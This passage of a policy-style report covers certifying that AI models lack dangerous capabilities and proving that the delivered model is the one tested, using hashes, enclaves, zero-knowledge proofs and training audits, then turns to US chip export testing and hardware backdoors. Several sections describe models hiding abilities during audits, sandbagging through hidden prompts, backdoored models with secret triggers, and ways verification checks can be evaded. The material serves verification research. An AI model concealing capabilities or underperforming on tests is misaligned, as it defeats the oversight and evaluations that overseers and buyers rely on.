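These figures are hard to compare. Document filtering lasted for 0.10 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment and for over 305 million in O'Brien and colleagues'. Much of the gap probably comes from differences between the tests. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which can improve quickly as the model picks up their vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked specialist questions. Rathi and Radford, who also used medical papers, found that document filtering lasted only 1.5 times as long as unlearning.

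A certificate therefore has to state the test and the price, and certifiers need a common procedure so that buyers can compare models. *TamperBench* (2026) is a step towards one. It collects attacks and defences in a single toolkit, includes both harmless and hostile retraining, and measures how harmful and how useful a model is afterwards.

### From small models to frontier models

The largest filtered model with a matching unfiltered version in these experiments has 6.9 billion parameters, while the grid model has 1.2 trillion. Companies already filter training data for commercial-scale models, as Moonshot did when it removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but they rarely release a matching unfiltered version for comparison.

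Encouragingly, Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that filtering weakens the unwanted capability more in larger models. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on any subject mostly by getting better at general language, which it can learn from other text. A large model has already mastered general language, so its further progress depends on the specialist material that the filter removed.

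The evidence on durability appears to conflict. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need a smaller share of their original training to recover a removed capability, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they need a larger share. Differences in experimental design may explain some of this. Rathi and Radford gave their larger models more training text, so the share would fall even if the number of retraining tokens stayed the same. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model about 315 billion tokens. For a certificate, the share matters less than the total cost of retraining, which clearly rose with model size in the protein models.

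Recovering a removed capability may remain affordable even in much larger models. Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the protein models' recovery cost grew roughly in proportion to size. If this continued, recovery would cost $19,000 to $32,000 for a model with 1.2 trillion parameters, or $900 to $1,600 if the cost depends only on the 60 billion parameters active at a time. These estimates are crude because they extrapolate from proteins to programming and far beyond the measured sizes. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, a criminal group could afford it, let alone a state.

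Larger models may also learn more from whatever a filter misses. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Halving is much weaker than removal, but real filters miss things too. Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their training data, so the filter let the unlabelled sensitive text through. The filtered model then predicted text on the forbidden subjects as well as an unfiltered model does after 85% of its training. The modular model did only as well as an unfiltered model does after 60%, apparently because its modules absorbed much of the unlabelled material too.

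### Can hacking be separated from programming?

The experiments with the clearest results removed bodies of knowledge, such as virology or medicine. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents but fails for general tendencies such as toxic language. The ability to write a cyberattack fits neither description well, because it combines facts about known weaknesses with ordinary programming skill.

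Some results suggest that a model can lose cybersecurity knowledge and keep its programming ability. Roland and colleagues kept ordinary code in the training data and steered cybersecurity papers into a removable module. With the module removed, their model was worse at predicting such papers and almost as good as before on everything else. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that training a finished model to fail questions on offensive security had little effect on its general knowledge or its answers about harmless computing. These studies measured text prediction and question answering, and neither asked the model to break into a computer system.

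Wallace and colleagues found that when gpt-oss failed a hacking exercise, the cause was usually a general weakness in carrying out long tasks. It managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon. Training it specifically on hacking hardly helped. Developers work hard to fix these weaknesses because they also hurt ordinary programming, and each fix is likely to make the model better at hacking. Filtering security papers out of the training data would not remove the persistence that Cloudflare saw in Mythos Preview.

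A lack of data would also hinder an attacker less in hacking than in biology. Wallace and colleagues took their hacking exercises from public competitions, so an attacker could assemble a similar set without $200,000 worth of expert work. Roland and colleagues warn that when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, no method may be able to separate them cleanly.

None of these experiments removed a capable coding agent's ability to write attacks and then measured both how well the agent still repaired software and how much it cost to restore that ability. The seller of the grid model would have to pay for that experiment. Without it, the laboratory could certify that the model lacks certain knowledge about attacks, but not that restoring its ability to write them would be expensive.

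## Proving that the delivered model is the one tested

Even if a laboratory certifies a model correctly, the seller may deliver a different one. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes this problem, in which users can't tell that the provider has switched models. The usual worry is that the customer gets something worse. *NANOZK*, a paper on proving which model produced an answer, lists cheaper models, heavy compression and stored replies as ways for an online provider to save money. But when a model is certified to lack a capability, the buyer may instead want a more capable substitute. The electricity company would rather have a model that can prove a flaw is real, so it and the seller may both gain from the switch, and neither will complain. The exporting state therefore needs evidence it can check for itself.

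A seller can also cheat while delivering the same model that was tested. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that customers of online models can't check the hidden prompt, the instructions a provider adds before the user's text. If the seller added an instruction to do badly during the test and removed it afterwards, the laboratory would get the wrong result even though it had tested the right weights.

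### Fingerprints of a model

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, typically 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same number, and nobody can feasibly find two different files that share one. The laboratory writes the hash of the tested weights into the certificate. If the model is downloadable, anyone who receives the weights can recompute the hash and confirm, with very little effort, that they are the weights the laboratory tested.

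After any change to the file, the hash no longer matches, even if the change is only retraining on a single example, quantization, or saving the same numbers in another format. The hash doesn't show how much the model has changed, so a harmless conversion looks the same as training on attack code. This strictness is justified, because Che and colleagues found that one training step could undo much of the effect of most unlearning methods. But every update then needs either a new test or a good argument that the old result still applies.

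Some safeguards, such as trained refusals, are part of the weights, so removing them changes the weights' hash. Others, such as filters, hidden prompts and account rules, are in separate files, and a seller could switch them off without changing that hash. A certificate that a capability is blocked should therefore include hashes of these files too. Even then, the hashes can show only that the seller has the certified files, not that its online service is using them.

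### A sealed model and a sealed test

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates and encrypts, so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what runs inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to test a model when the seller won't reveal its weights and the laboratory won't reveal its questions. For the grid model, the procedure would go as follows:

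1. The laboratory and the exporting state agree on a test program. An enclave starts up from published software and creates a fresh pair of keys: a public key for encrypting files and a secret key for opening them.
2. The chip hashes the software that has started and signs the result, together with the public key, using a signing key built into the hardware. This is hardware attestation.
3. The seller and the laboratory each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the published software. The seller then encrypts the weights and the laboratory encrypts the test, so that only the enclave can open them.
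4. The enclave decrypts and hashes both, then runs the test in a restricted area where neither the model nor the test program can interfere with anything else. It produces a single overall result.
5. The chip signs a statement that ties together the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the result. The enclave publishes the statement in a public log.

The seller never sees the questions, so it can't train the model on them. When the model goes into service, another enclave loads the weights and stops if their hash doesn't match the one in the log. That enclave can also sign each answer, together with the prompt and the test result. This would suit a copy hosted abroad on machines in the host's custody.

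Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Amazon's enclaves, which run on ordinary processors, and tested a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Running the model in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, which is 2.2 times the $2.61 for the same kind of processor without an enclave and about 48 times the $0.12 for a graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the ordinary processor with the graphics chip. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the graphics chip. At that speed, a single hacking attempt with the 50-million-token budget that McFadyen and colleagues used would take about 315 days.

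Enclaves on graphics chips should add much less overhead, which Schnabl and colleagues expect to be as low as fivefold. But they wrote in 2025 that such enclaves could not yet span several chips. The grid model needs many chips because its 1.2 trillion parameters take up 1,200 gigabytes at one byte each.

Their solution for large models is to have an enclave compress the model and sign a statement linking the hash of the original to that of the smaller copy, which the laboratory then tests. This is reasonable for showing that a model is good at something, but it is risky for certifying that it lacks an ability, because compression tends to make models worse and the laboratory could miss an ability that the original has. The prototype's compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, while the uncompressed version scored 58.9%, though the uncompressed version also had a larger context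 to work with.

### What the signature depends on

Everyone who relies on these signatures has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which could sign a false statement or be ordered to. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each party can choose which signature to trust. An importing state that distrusts American chips would need this option. Using several systems increases the seller's risk, because a flaw in any one of them could expose the weights.

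The parties also have to trust whoever has physical access to the machine. In 2025 researchers published physical attacks that extracted signing keys from widely used enclave systems. Someone with such a key could sign a report of a test that never took place, or defeat location checks that rely on keys in chips. A verifier can reject hardware that reports running a version of its basic software with known flaws, but that doesn't help much if the attacker already has a valid key. A seller that runs the test in its own data centre has plenty of time alone with the machine. For an export certificate, the enclave should therefore be in a building that the laboratory controls, or in a neutral data centre of the kind the UN board describes.

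### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets the seller show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the secret data it used. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, apply this to model testing. Let W be the weights and H(W) their hash. For each test question x, the seller publishes

(x, f(x, W), π, H(W))

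where f(x, W) is the model's answer and π is a proof that weights with this hash produced it. A further proof can combine all of these into one score, so that the seller doesn't have to publish the individual answers.

Most such systems turn the model's calculations into equations between polynomials, whose values come from a large finite set of numbers F. If the seller has cheated, some polynomial that should be zero everywhere is not. A one-variable polynomial of degree d that isn't zero everywhere is zero at no more than d points, so a check at one random point misses the error with probability at most d/|F|. *Sable* (Solberg 2026) uses a set of about 2¹²⁴ numbers for most of these checks, which makes missing an error by chance practically impossible.

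The difficulty has always been cost. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds to prove one step of a language model with 250,000 parameters, and each token takes a step. Later systems are far faster:

| System | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds for one token | 2.7 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one inference | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
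| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for a 4,096-token sequence | 19 seconds | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400.7 billion | 58.8 seconds for one token after a 1,024-token prompt | About 21 seconds | Yes |

The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and those for FlashProve, which Anthropic built, come from *Maverick* (2026). The hardware differs, and so does the scope of the proofs. FlashProve normally checks only the next token after a passage, whereas Sable covers a whole reply, including the point where it stops. FlashProve is also more efficient in batches, processing about 111 tokens per second when it handles 24 passages together, according to Solberg.

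At these speeds, proofs of long hacking tests are affordable. Sable proves a sequence of 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds, using 28 cents' worth of computing, so 50 million tokens would cost about $850 and take a single chip two weeks. At that length, all 71 exercises in McFadyen and colleagues' set would cost about $61,000, and the work could be split across many chips. However, a hacking agent may need sequences longer than 16,384 tokens, and Sable ran out of memory at 32,768.

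Each Sable proof also leaks a little information about the weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs are enough to reconstruct all the weights, and the 71 exercises would require more than 200,000 proofs. Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public. A seller with closed weights needs a system like FlashProve.

Exact proofs also require exact arithmetic. Models normally run on rounded decimal numbers, and the results vary slightly with the software and with how many requests the chip handles at once. Sable proves the output of a whole-number version of the model. That version's first choice of next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time, so the laboratory would have to test the whole-number version and the seller would have to deliver it. Song's system is meant to work with ordinary serving software, but it took 450 seconds of graphics-chip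 time on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

This kind of proof covers what the model wrote, but the score in a hacking exercise depends on whether the attack worked in a practice network, which is a separate computation. South and colleagues met a milder form of this problem with programming tests, where a private proof of the score would also have to cover running the code. The laboratory would probably run the practice network itself and use the proofs only to confirm which model it was testing.

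### Spot checks on an online service

The seller doesn't have to prove every answer. South and colleagues suggest that it reply immediately and produce a proof later, or only when challenged. As with sampling a large batch of chips, if an uncertified model produces 5% of the answers, 59 random challenges have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. The inspector has to choose which answers to challenge, drawing from all customers' traffic, because a customer who receives a stronger model has no reason to ask for a proof. Even then, a small sample would probably miss a seller that gives the stronger model to only one customer.

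A laboratory that holds a copy of the weights can use checks that need less computation. *TOPLOC*, for example, stores a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal signals for every 32 tokens. In tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. An inspector can check the fingerprints much faster than the model produced the answers. The evidence is statistical, so a determined seller might find a way to evade the check, but it takes little enough computation to run all the time.

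### Proving what went into the training

A seller may want credit for leaving attack code out of the training data, since filtering generally withstands retraining longer than unlearning does. A hash of the finished weights doesn't show what data the model was trained on. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the seller give an inspector the training data in order, the training code and settings, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The inspector could repeat the whole training run, but that would take as much computing as the original, so the paper suggests three checks that need less.

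The inspector can re-run part of the training. Starting from checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁, the inspector trains on the data declared for segment i, gets a result Ŵᵢ, and compares it with the checkpoint Wᵢ that the seller reported. Hardware noise prevents an exact match, so the test is whether the gap is small compared with the distance the weights moved:

‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖) < ε

where ε is a tolerance fixed in advance.

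Another check uses memorisation. A model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. For a piece of text d, the inspector calculates

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

where loss measures how badly the model predicts. If the seller really used d in segment i, M should jump at checkpoint i. The inspector can test this on 1% of the data, which brings the total cost of the new checks to 1.3% of the original training computation.

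Finally, the seller must derive the model's random starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single character of the data then changes both. This stops the seller from choosing a convenient starting point, or from later inventing a second dataset that seems to lead to the same model.

These checks catch large deceptions well. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) raises the case of a developer that first trains on undeclared data and then on the declared set. An inspector can expose this by checking the first checkpoint against the fixed starting point, but not by re-running a late segment, because the late segments are genuine. If the seller joins the end of one training run to the beginning of another, the weights jump suddenly at the join, and later checkpoints show no memorization of the data used before it.

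Small additions are much harder to catch. The memorisation test can't find undeclared text, because the inspector doesn't know what to look for. Re-running the right segment would reveal a large enough addition, but an inspector who picks 3 of 18 segments at random has a one-in-six chance of including a particular one. An unusually large change in the weights may point to the right segment. The smallest addition tested, 5% of one segment or about 25 million tokens, was visible. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of data in a few segments would escape detection. Glarou and Jaggi restored their most resistant model with 2.09 million tokens, less than a tenth of that smallest addition. The two experiments used different models and subjects, but a seller could plausibly hide enough attack code to matter.

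The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the data doesn't exist until the model produces it. This is a serious gap for the grid model, since reinforcement learning is an important way to train coding agents. The largest model in the experiments had only 1 billion parameters. The inspector also needs access to the seller's data, code and weights, and hardware similar to the seller's.

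Hardware attestation can keep more of this private. Aguirre and Millet describe a demonstration by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that advocates AI safety, and the company Mithril Security. A security chip on the server hashes the system software as the machine starts, then signs a record linking the training code and data to the finished weights. The demonstration covered only fine-tuning on public data, nobody outside had audited it, and Aguirre and Millet give no figure for the overhead. Zero-knowledge proofs of training are at an even earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of up to 13 billion parameters, but it doesn't prove a full training run. It estimates proving times by adding up benchmarks of separate operations on synthetic data.

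An undeclared training run affects each kind of evidence differently:

| Evidence | What it establishes | Undeclared run before the test | Undeclared run after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Which file the laboratory tested | No effect | Breaks the match |
| Attested or zero-knowledge evaluation | Which model got which score on which test | No effect, though the score reflects whatever the model shows | Breaks the match |
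| Attested training | Which code and data turned the starting weights into the final ones | Hidden if it produced the starting weights | Breaks the match |
| Training records with partial re-running | That the declared data account for most of the training | Probably caught if large, probably missed if small | Breaks the match |

### A valid proof of a poor test

South and colleagues acknowledge that a verified evaluation is only as useful as the evaluation itself. Cedar, the model that hid its abilities across many tasks in the auditing game, would have received a valid signed statement of its low score. The signature would prove that Cedar got that score on the test, even though it still had the abilities it hid.

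A sealed test could still include serious elicitation. The enclave runs whatever program the parties agreed on, so the laboratory could have it train the model on a correct attack before scoring it. The signed statement would then link the hash of the original model to its score after retraining, without the laboratory seeing the weights. The design does not rule this out, though Schnabl and colleagues ran only fixed sets of questions, and retraining a large model would need enclaves on many graphics chips.

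The secrecy makes it harder to notice when a test has gone wrong. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, the scoring program couldn't read some of the model's answers to the general-knowledge questions because of their format. Excluding those answers raises the score from 51.4% to 57.4%. A laboratory that receives only the overall result could mistake a formatting problem for a lack of ability, so the test program should also report how many answers it couldn't score and how many attempts ended in a tool failure.

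## Laboratory tests of exported chips

A chip's speed is easier to certify than a model's abilities, because a regulator can set a numerical limit and a laboratory can measure whether the chip meets it. Since 15 January 2026, the United States has required this kind of test for advanced AI chips sold to China. Chinese regulators have asked for assurance that American chips contain no secret functions, which is much harder for a laboratory to give.

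The US requirement comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, the Bureau presumed it would refuse a licence for these chips. It now considers each application on its merits if the chip was already on sale in the United States and stays below limits on computing power and memory speed. An independent laboratory must also review every shipment before it leaves the country.

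### The two limits

US export rules measure a chip's computing power by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate for multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, measured in trillions of times per second. The 2 is there because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The bit length is the length of the numbers being multiplied, and including it stops a chip from looking more powerful just because it works on shorter numbers. If a chip handles several lengths, the highest result counts.

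3DTested's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* lists a peak of 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second for Nvidia's H200. That figure already includes the factor of 2, so the TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The table compares four chips using their manufacturers' published speeds.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP (limit: below 21,000) | Memory bandwidth, GB/s (limit: below 6,500) |
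|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307.4 | 20,918 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

The H200 is well below both limits, and the B200 is clearly not compliant. AMD's MI325X is within 0.4% of the TPP limit, which suggests that officials set the limit with that chip in mind.

Timing a chip can prove that it breaks the limit but not that it complies, because real programs run below the chip's theoretical peak. To calculate that peak, the laboratory needs to know how many multiplications the chip can do per clock cycle and how fast the clock can run. For the H200, these are about 270,000 multiplications per cycle and 1.83 billion cycles per second, which reproduce the published figure.

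Manufacturers also build spare processing units into their chips and switch some off, so that they can still sell chips with small defects. The H200's processor has 144 main units, of which 132 are on. Switching on the other 12 would raise its TPP to about 17,300, and the chip would reach the limit only if its clock also ran 22% faster. The MI325X uses 304 of its 320 units, and switching on the rest would raise its TPP to about 22,000, which is above the limit. This doesn't matter if AMD has disabled the spare units permanently, but if software could switch them on, the extra speed is a blocked capability that a test of the chip as delivered would not reveal.

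### What the laboratory certifies

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company from China or another country on the US arms-embargo list can control it. The laboratory can't own a stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the sale, and it may earn only its fee from the export.

The laboratory may test a representative sample of its own choosing from each batch. It must confirm that four figures are no higher than the exporter stated in the licence application: TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth (how fast the chip exchanges data with other devices) and the amount of memory in the chip's package. This policy limits only TPP and memory bandwidth. The exporter sends the laboratory's certificate to the Bureau before the chips leave.

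A third-party laboratory signs a precise claim about an identified shipment, which is more than any export rule has required for an AI model. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule sets no sample size, test method or confidence level, and it requires the laboratory to have expertise but not accreditation. Even a small sample can check a speed limit, so the missing sample size matters little. The lack of an accreditation requirement matters more, because the exporter chooses and pays the laboratory.

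The Bureau's main power over a laboratory is that it can revoke the laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason. Exporters using that laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they name another. The threat of revocation should make a laboratory careful, but it doesn't address chips that have already been exported. The Bureau also promises to check exporters' certifications routinely, by whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

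The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on chip exports to China does not require a security test. Its summary mentions only performance specifications, and its security conditions concern the buyer's premises and procedures. The laboratory must confirm the "technical capabilities and functions" described in the application, but this would not cover a secret function, which no applicant would describe. The Bureau's press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), nevertheless describes the tests as verifying a chip's "performance and security". Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* repeated this looser wording in November 2026. Readers could easily conclude from it that American laboratories are checking these chips for backdoors.

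The tests also help the government collect money. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan and could have gone straight to China. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that sending them through an American laboratory lets the government charge a 25% import tariff. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the detour may be a way to avoid that ban. This doesn't make the tests worthless, but the government had a reason to require them regardless of how much they revealed.

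### What has been shipped

Exporters must tell the Bureau the name and address of the laboratory they use. They don't have to tell the public, and neither the Bureau nor the chipmakers seem to have named one. Outsiders therefore can't check a laboratory's independence, its methods or how many shipments it has rejected.

More is known about the licences. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and the Bureau approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and that the records still listed the chips as "approved, not shipped" on 11 May.

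Deliveries started slowly. In July the official in charge of the Bureau told Congress that exports of the H200 had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each by late August, and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter ending on 25 October, a figure that covers all its Hopper chips, not just the H200. On 17 November its interim chief executive said that the company was no longer shipping the H200 but did not explain why, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

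By then the larger obstacle was China's withholding of import approval. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who estimated the Hong Kong stockpile at about 600,000 H200s. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The Korea Herald's *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China with some conditions* gives a price of about $27,000 per chip. At that price, the quarter's sales would cover roughly 89,000 chips, while the stockpile would be worth about $16 billion. Nvidia may not have counted all the chips as sold, or the estimate may be too high. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if the chips came from the United States under these licences, laboratories should already have certified every shipment.

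### Promises about the buyer

CNAS called the rule's safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable". The rule's conditions differ a good deal in how far the Bureau could check them:

| Condition | Evidence required | Can the Bureau check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's performance is as stated | Laboratory certificate | Yes, before export |
| Exports of the chip to China stay within half of US sales | Exporter's shipment figures | Yes, from sales records |
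| No delay for US customers | Exporter's supporting data | Partly, since it depends on what the factories would otherwise have made |
| No military or blacklisted user | Exporter's confirmation | Partly before export, hardly at all afterwards |
| No unauthorised remote users | A list of intended users and the buyer's description of how it screens customers | Only with the buyer's cooperation |
| The chips are physically secure | Exporter's description of the site | Only by visiting |

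The criticism goes too far for the first two conditions. CNAS itself describes the laboratory test as an independent layer of verification, and the cap on China's share can be checked by arithmetic. One case in the licence records is worth checking. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* lists approvals of about 75,000 AMD chips each for DiDi and for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. Yet by the estimates CNAS uses, AMD had sold MI325Xs equivalent to only 97,000 H200s worldwide, so half of its US sales would be less than 50,000. AMD may have sold more than that, the licences may include other models, or AMD may not have planned to ship the full amount. The Bureau could find out from the company's records.

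CNAS is much more persuasive about buyers. It points out that a Chinese company can pass imported chips on to another, and that Chinese law obliges companies to help the military and security services, whatever they have promised an American exporter. The rule addresses these risks mostly through paperwork. The exporter sends the Bureau the buyer's description of its screening procedures, but no clause provides for inspecting the buyer's data centre.

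Paperwork checks seem to have failed in at least one case that an inspector could have caught before export. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* reports that New Matrix, a company near Beijing, passed the Commerce Department's review, but New York Times reporters found its building empty. The property manager had no record of the company. Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as low in every application, according to the committee's findings reported by Inquisitr. In the Bureau's defence, it approved only about a quarter of the chips requested, and it says several agencies take part in the decisions.

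The laboratory certificate is the strongest part of the rule, but it addresses the smaller concern. It confirms that a chip is an H200 and not something faster. The critics are concerned about who will use several hundred thousand H200s, which is a matter for end-use controls, including the location checks that CNAS recommends.

### The H20 dispute

China had raised its own concern six months before the rule. Nvidia had designed the H20, a much slower chip, to sell in China under earlier US limits. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's alleged backdoor risks and submit supporting documents. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and said that American experts considered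 Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology mature.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, that a secret control built into hardware would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. He gave the example of the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government scheme for encryption with built-in official access, in which researchers found serious flaws.

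These are good reasons for a company not to build a backdoor, but they aren't evidence about the H20. In conformity assessment terms, Nvidia had issued a first-party declaration, which the regulator was unlikely to accept from a company subject to American law. The accusers offered no better evidence. On 10 August 玉渊谭天, a state-media commentary account, said the H20 could be shut down remotely through a hardware backdoor, but this was a claim about what is possible rather than a finding about any chip.

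The dispute seems to have produced no public test results. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia told suppliers to stop work on it. James recounts how the summons and the state-media campaign led to a ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres. It is hard to tell how much of this was about security, and better proof might have made no difference. China was also trying to build up its own chip industry, and AsiaOne attributes the later hold-up of the H200 to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology.

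A certificate under the January rule would not have shown that the chips lacked a shutdown circuit, because it covers only speed. It must also come from an American laboratory, which makes sense for the exporting state but would not reassure a buyer who suspects the American government. Running the chip would not rule out a shutdown circuit either, because the circuit, like a backdoored model, could stay inactive until it receives a secret input that no tester would hit by chance. An inspector therefore has to examine the chip's circuitry directly.

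### Comparing a chip with its design

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) provides the best public measurement of what such an inspection can find. The study used four chips from successive manufacturing generations, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, with smaller numbers meaning finer circuits. One team made small changes to the design files so that the finished chips no longer matched them in a few places, a cheap substitute for tampering with real chips. The other team then had to find every mismatch.

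To check the chips against their design files, researchers removed each chip's packaging, ground away the silicon from the back until the transistors were exposed, and photographed the whole surface with an electron microscope. A design file specifies which type of cell, a standard building block of a few transistors, belongs in each position. Software aligned the images with the design file and compared them cell by cell.

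The team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip. It also wrongly flagged about 500 of more than 1.5 million cells, or about one in 3,000.

This is a strong result, especially compared with the experiments on concealed abilities in models, where examiners did little better than chance. If the 40 changes were typical, the method detects at least 82% of such changes, with 95% confidence. But the misses were on the newest chip tested, and the H200 is made with a far finer process, which CNAS describes as four-nanometre. The H200 also has about 80 billion transistors. On a chip with a billion cells, the same false-alarm rate would leave inspectors more than 300,000 places to re-examine. Puschner and colleagues expected better microscopes and cleaner conditions to improve the results, and a state could afford both.

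The inspectors also need the design files. Without these, the inspectors would have a detailed picture of a chip but couldn't tell which parts should be there. The files are among Nvidia's most valuable secrets, and Nvidia would be handing them to the government of a country that is trying to build rival chips. A neutral laboratory could hold them instead, if both sides could agree on one.

The method destroys every chip it examines. If the foundry (the factory that makes the chips) altered the pattern it prints them from, every chip carries the change, so testing a few is enough. But to have a 95% chance of finding a single altered chip among 10,000 H200s, inspectors would have to destroy about 9,500 of them, worth about $257 million at $27,000 each. Silicon is partly transparent to infrared light, and the engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang has used this to photograph chips through the back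 without harming them. These pictures show the larger blocks of a circuit but are too coarse to show individual cells.

Some alterations leave the shapes on a chip unchanged. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), a well-known example cited in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), showed that a factory could change how a transistor behaves by altering the impurities added to the silicon, without changing any wire or outline. Applied to the design of an Intel random-number generator, the change made the output predictable to the attacker, yet the generator still passed its built-in checks and standard tests of randomness. Later researchers found ways to see such changes under an electron microscope, but an inspector who compares only shapes could miss them.

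A more basic problem for the H20 is that the Chinese regulator suspected the designer. Puschner and colleagues assumed that the design files could be trusted but that the foundry might be dishonest, which is the position of an American company that has its chips made abroad. If Nvidia had built in a shutdown circuit, it would appear in both the design files and the chip, and the two would match. To rule that out, an inspector would have to understand what every part of the design is for. That is a much larger job than comparing pictures, and nobody has measured how often it succeeds on a chip of this size.

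### Firmware and updates

Even a complete understanding of the circuits would not cover the firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip and manages its power, memory and security. A remote shutdown would be easier to put in firmware than in silicon, and examining the circuit layout under a microscope would not reveal it. The same is true of other components on the board, such as the controllers that regulate power and let an administrator manage the machine remotely.

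A laboratory could read the firmware's source code, compile it and compare its hash with that of the version on the chip, much as it would identify a model's weights. This is more practical than auditing the silicon, and Nvidia could allow it without revealing its processors' layout. But the certificate would last only until the next firmware update. Nvidia's chips accept only firmware that carries the company's digital signature. This keeps out other attackers, but it would not reassure a buyer who distrusts Nvidia or thinks a government could order the company to sign malicious firmware.

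A buyer who can't establish that a hidden function is absent may still be able to block it. A remote command has to come from outside the chip, so a data centre could keep the chips off the internet and inspect all incoming data. This would work against most of what the Chinese regulator described, but the data centre couldn't rent out the machines as freely. It wouldn't stop a function set to act on a certain date. The data centre would also have to decide whether to install Nvidia's updates, which could carry a new command but could also fix flaws that other attackers use.

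## Chips built to limit what buyers can do

The exporting state worries that a buyer might use legally sold chips for something the state wanted to prevent, or rent them to someone who will. Cutting a data centre's chips off from the internet doesn't address this concern, because it protects the buyer from the seller. Examining a chip can't show how it will be used, because an AI chip multiplies and adds numbers in the same way for a weather forecast as for a cyberattack. The hazard depends mainly on how many chips there are, how fast they exchange data, and who uses them.

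The grid model needs 1,200 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes each, are just enough to run it. At 40% of peak speed, those 16 chips would take more than 50 years to train it, while 10,000 would take about a month. A certificate that a chip can't be used to train such a model therefore has to describe a limit on combining chips that holds after the sale. In the terms used for models, training is a blocked capability, so the right evidence comes from attacking whatever blocks it.

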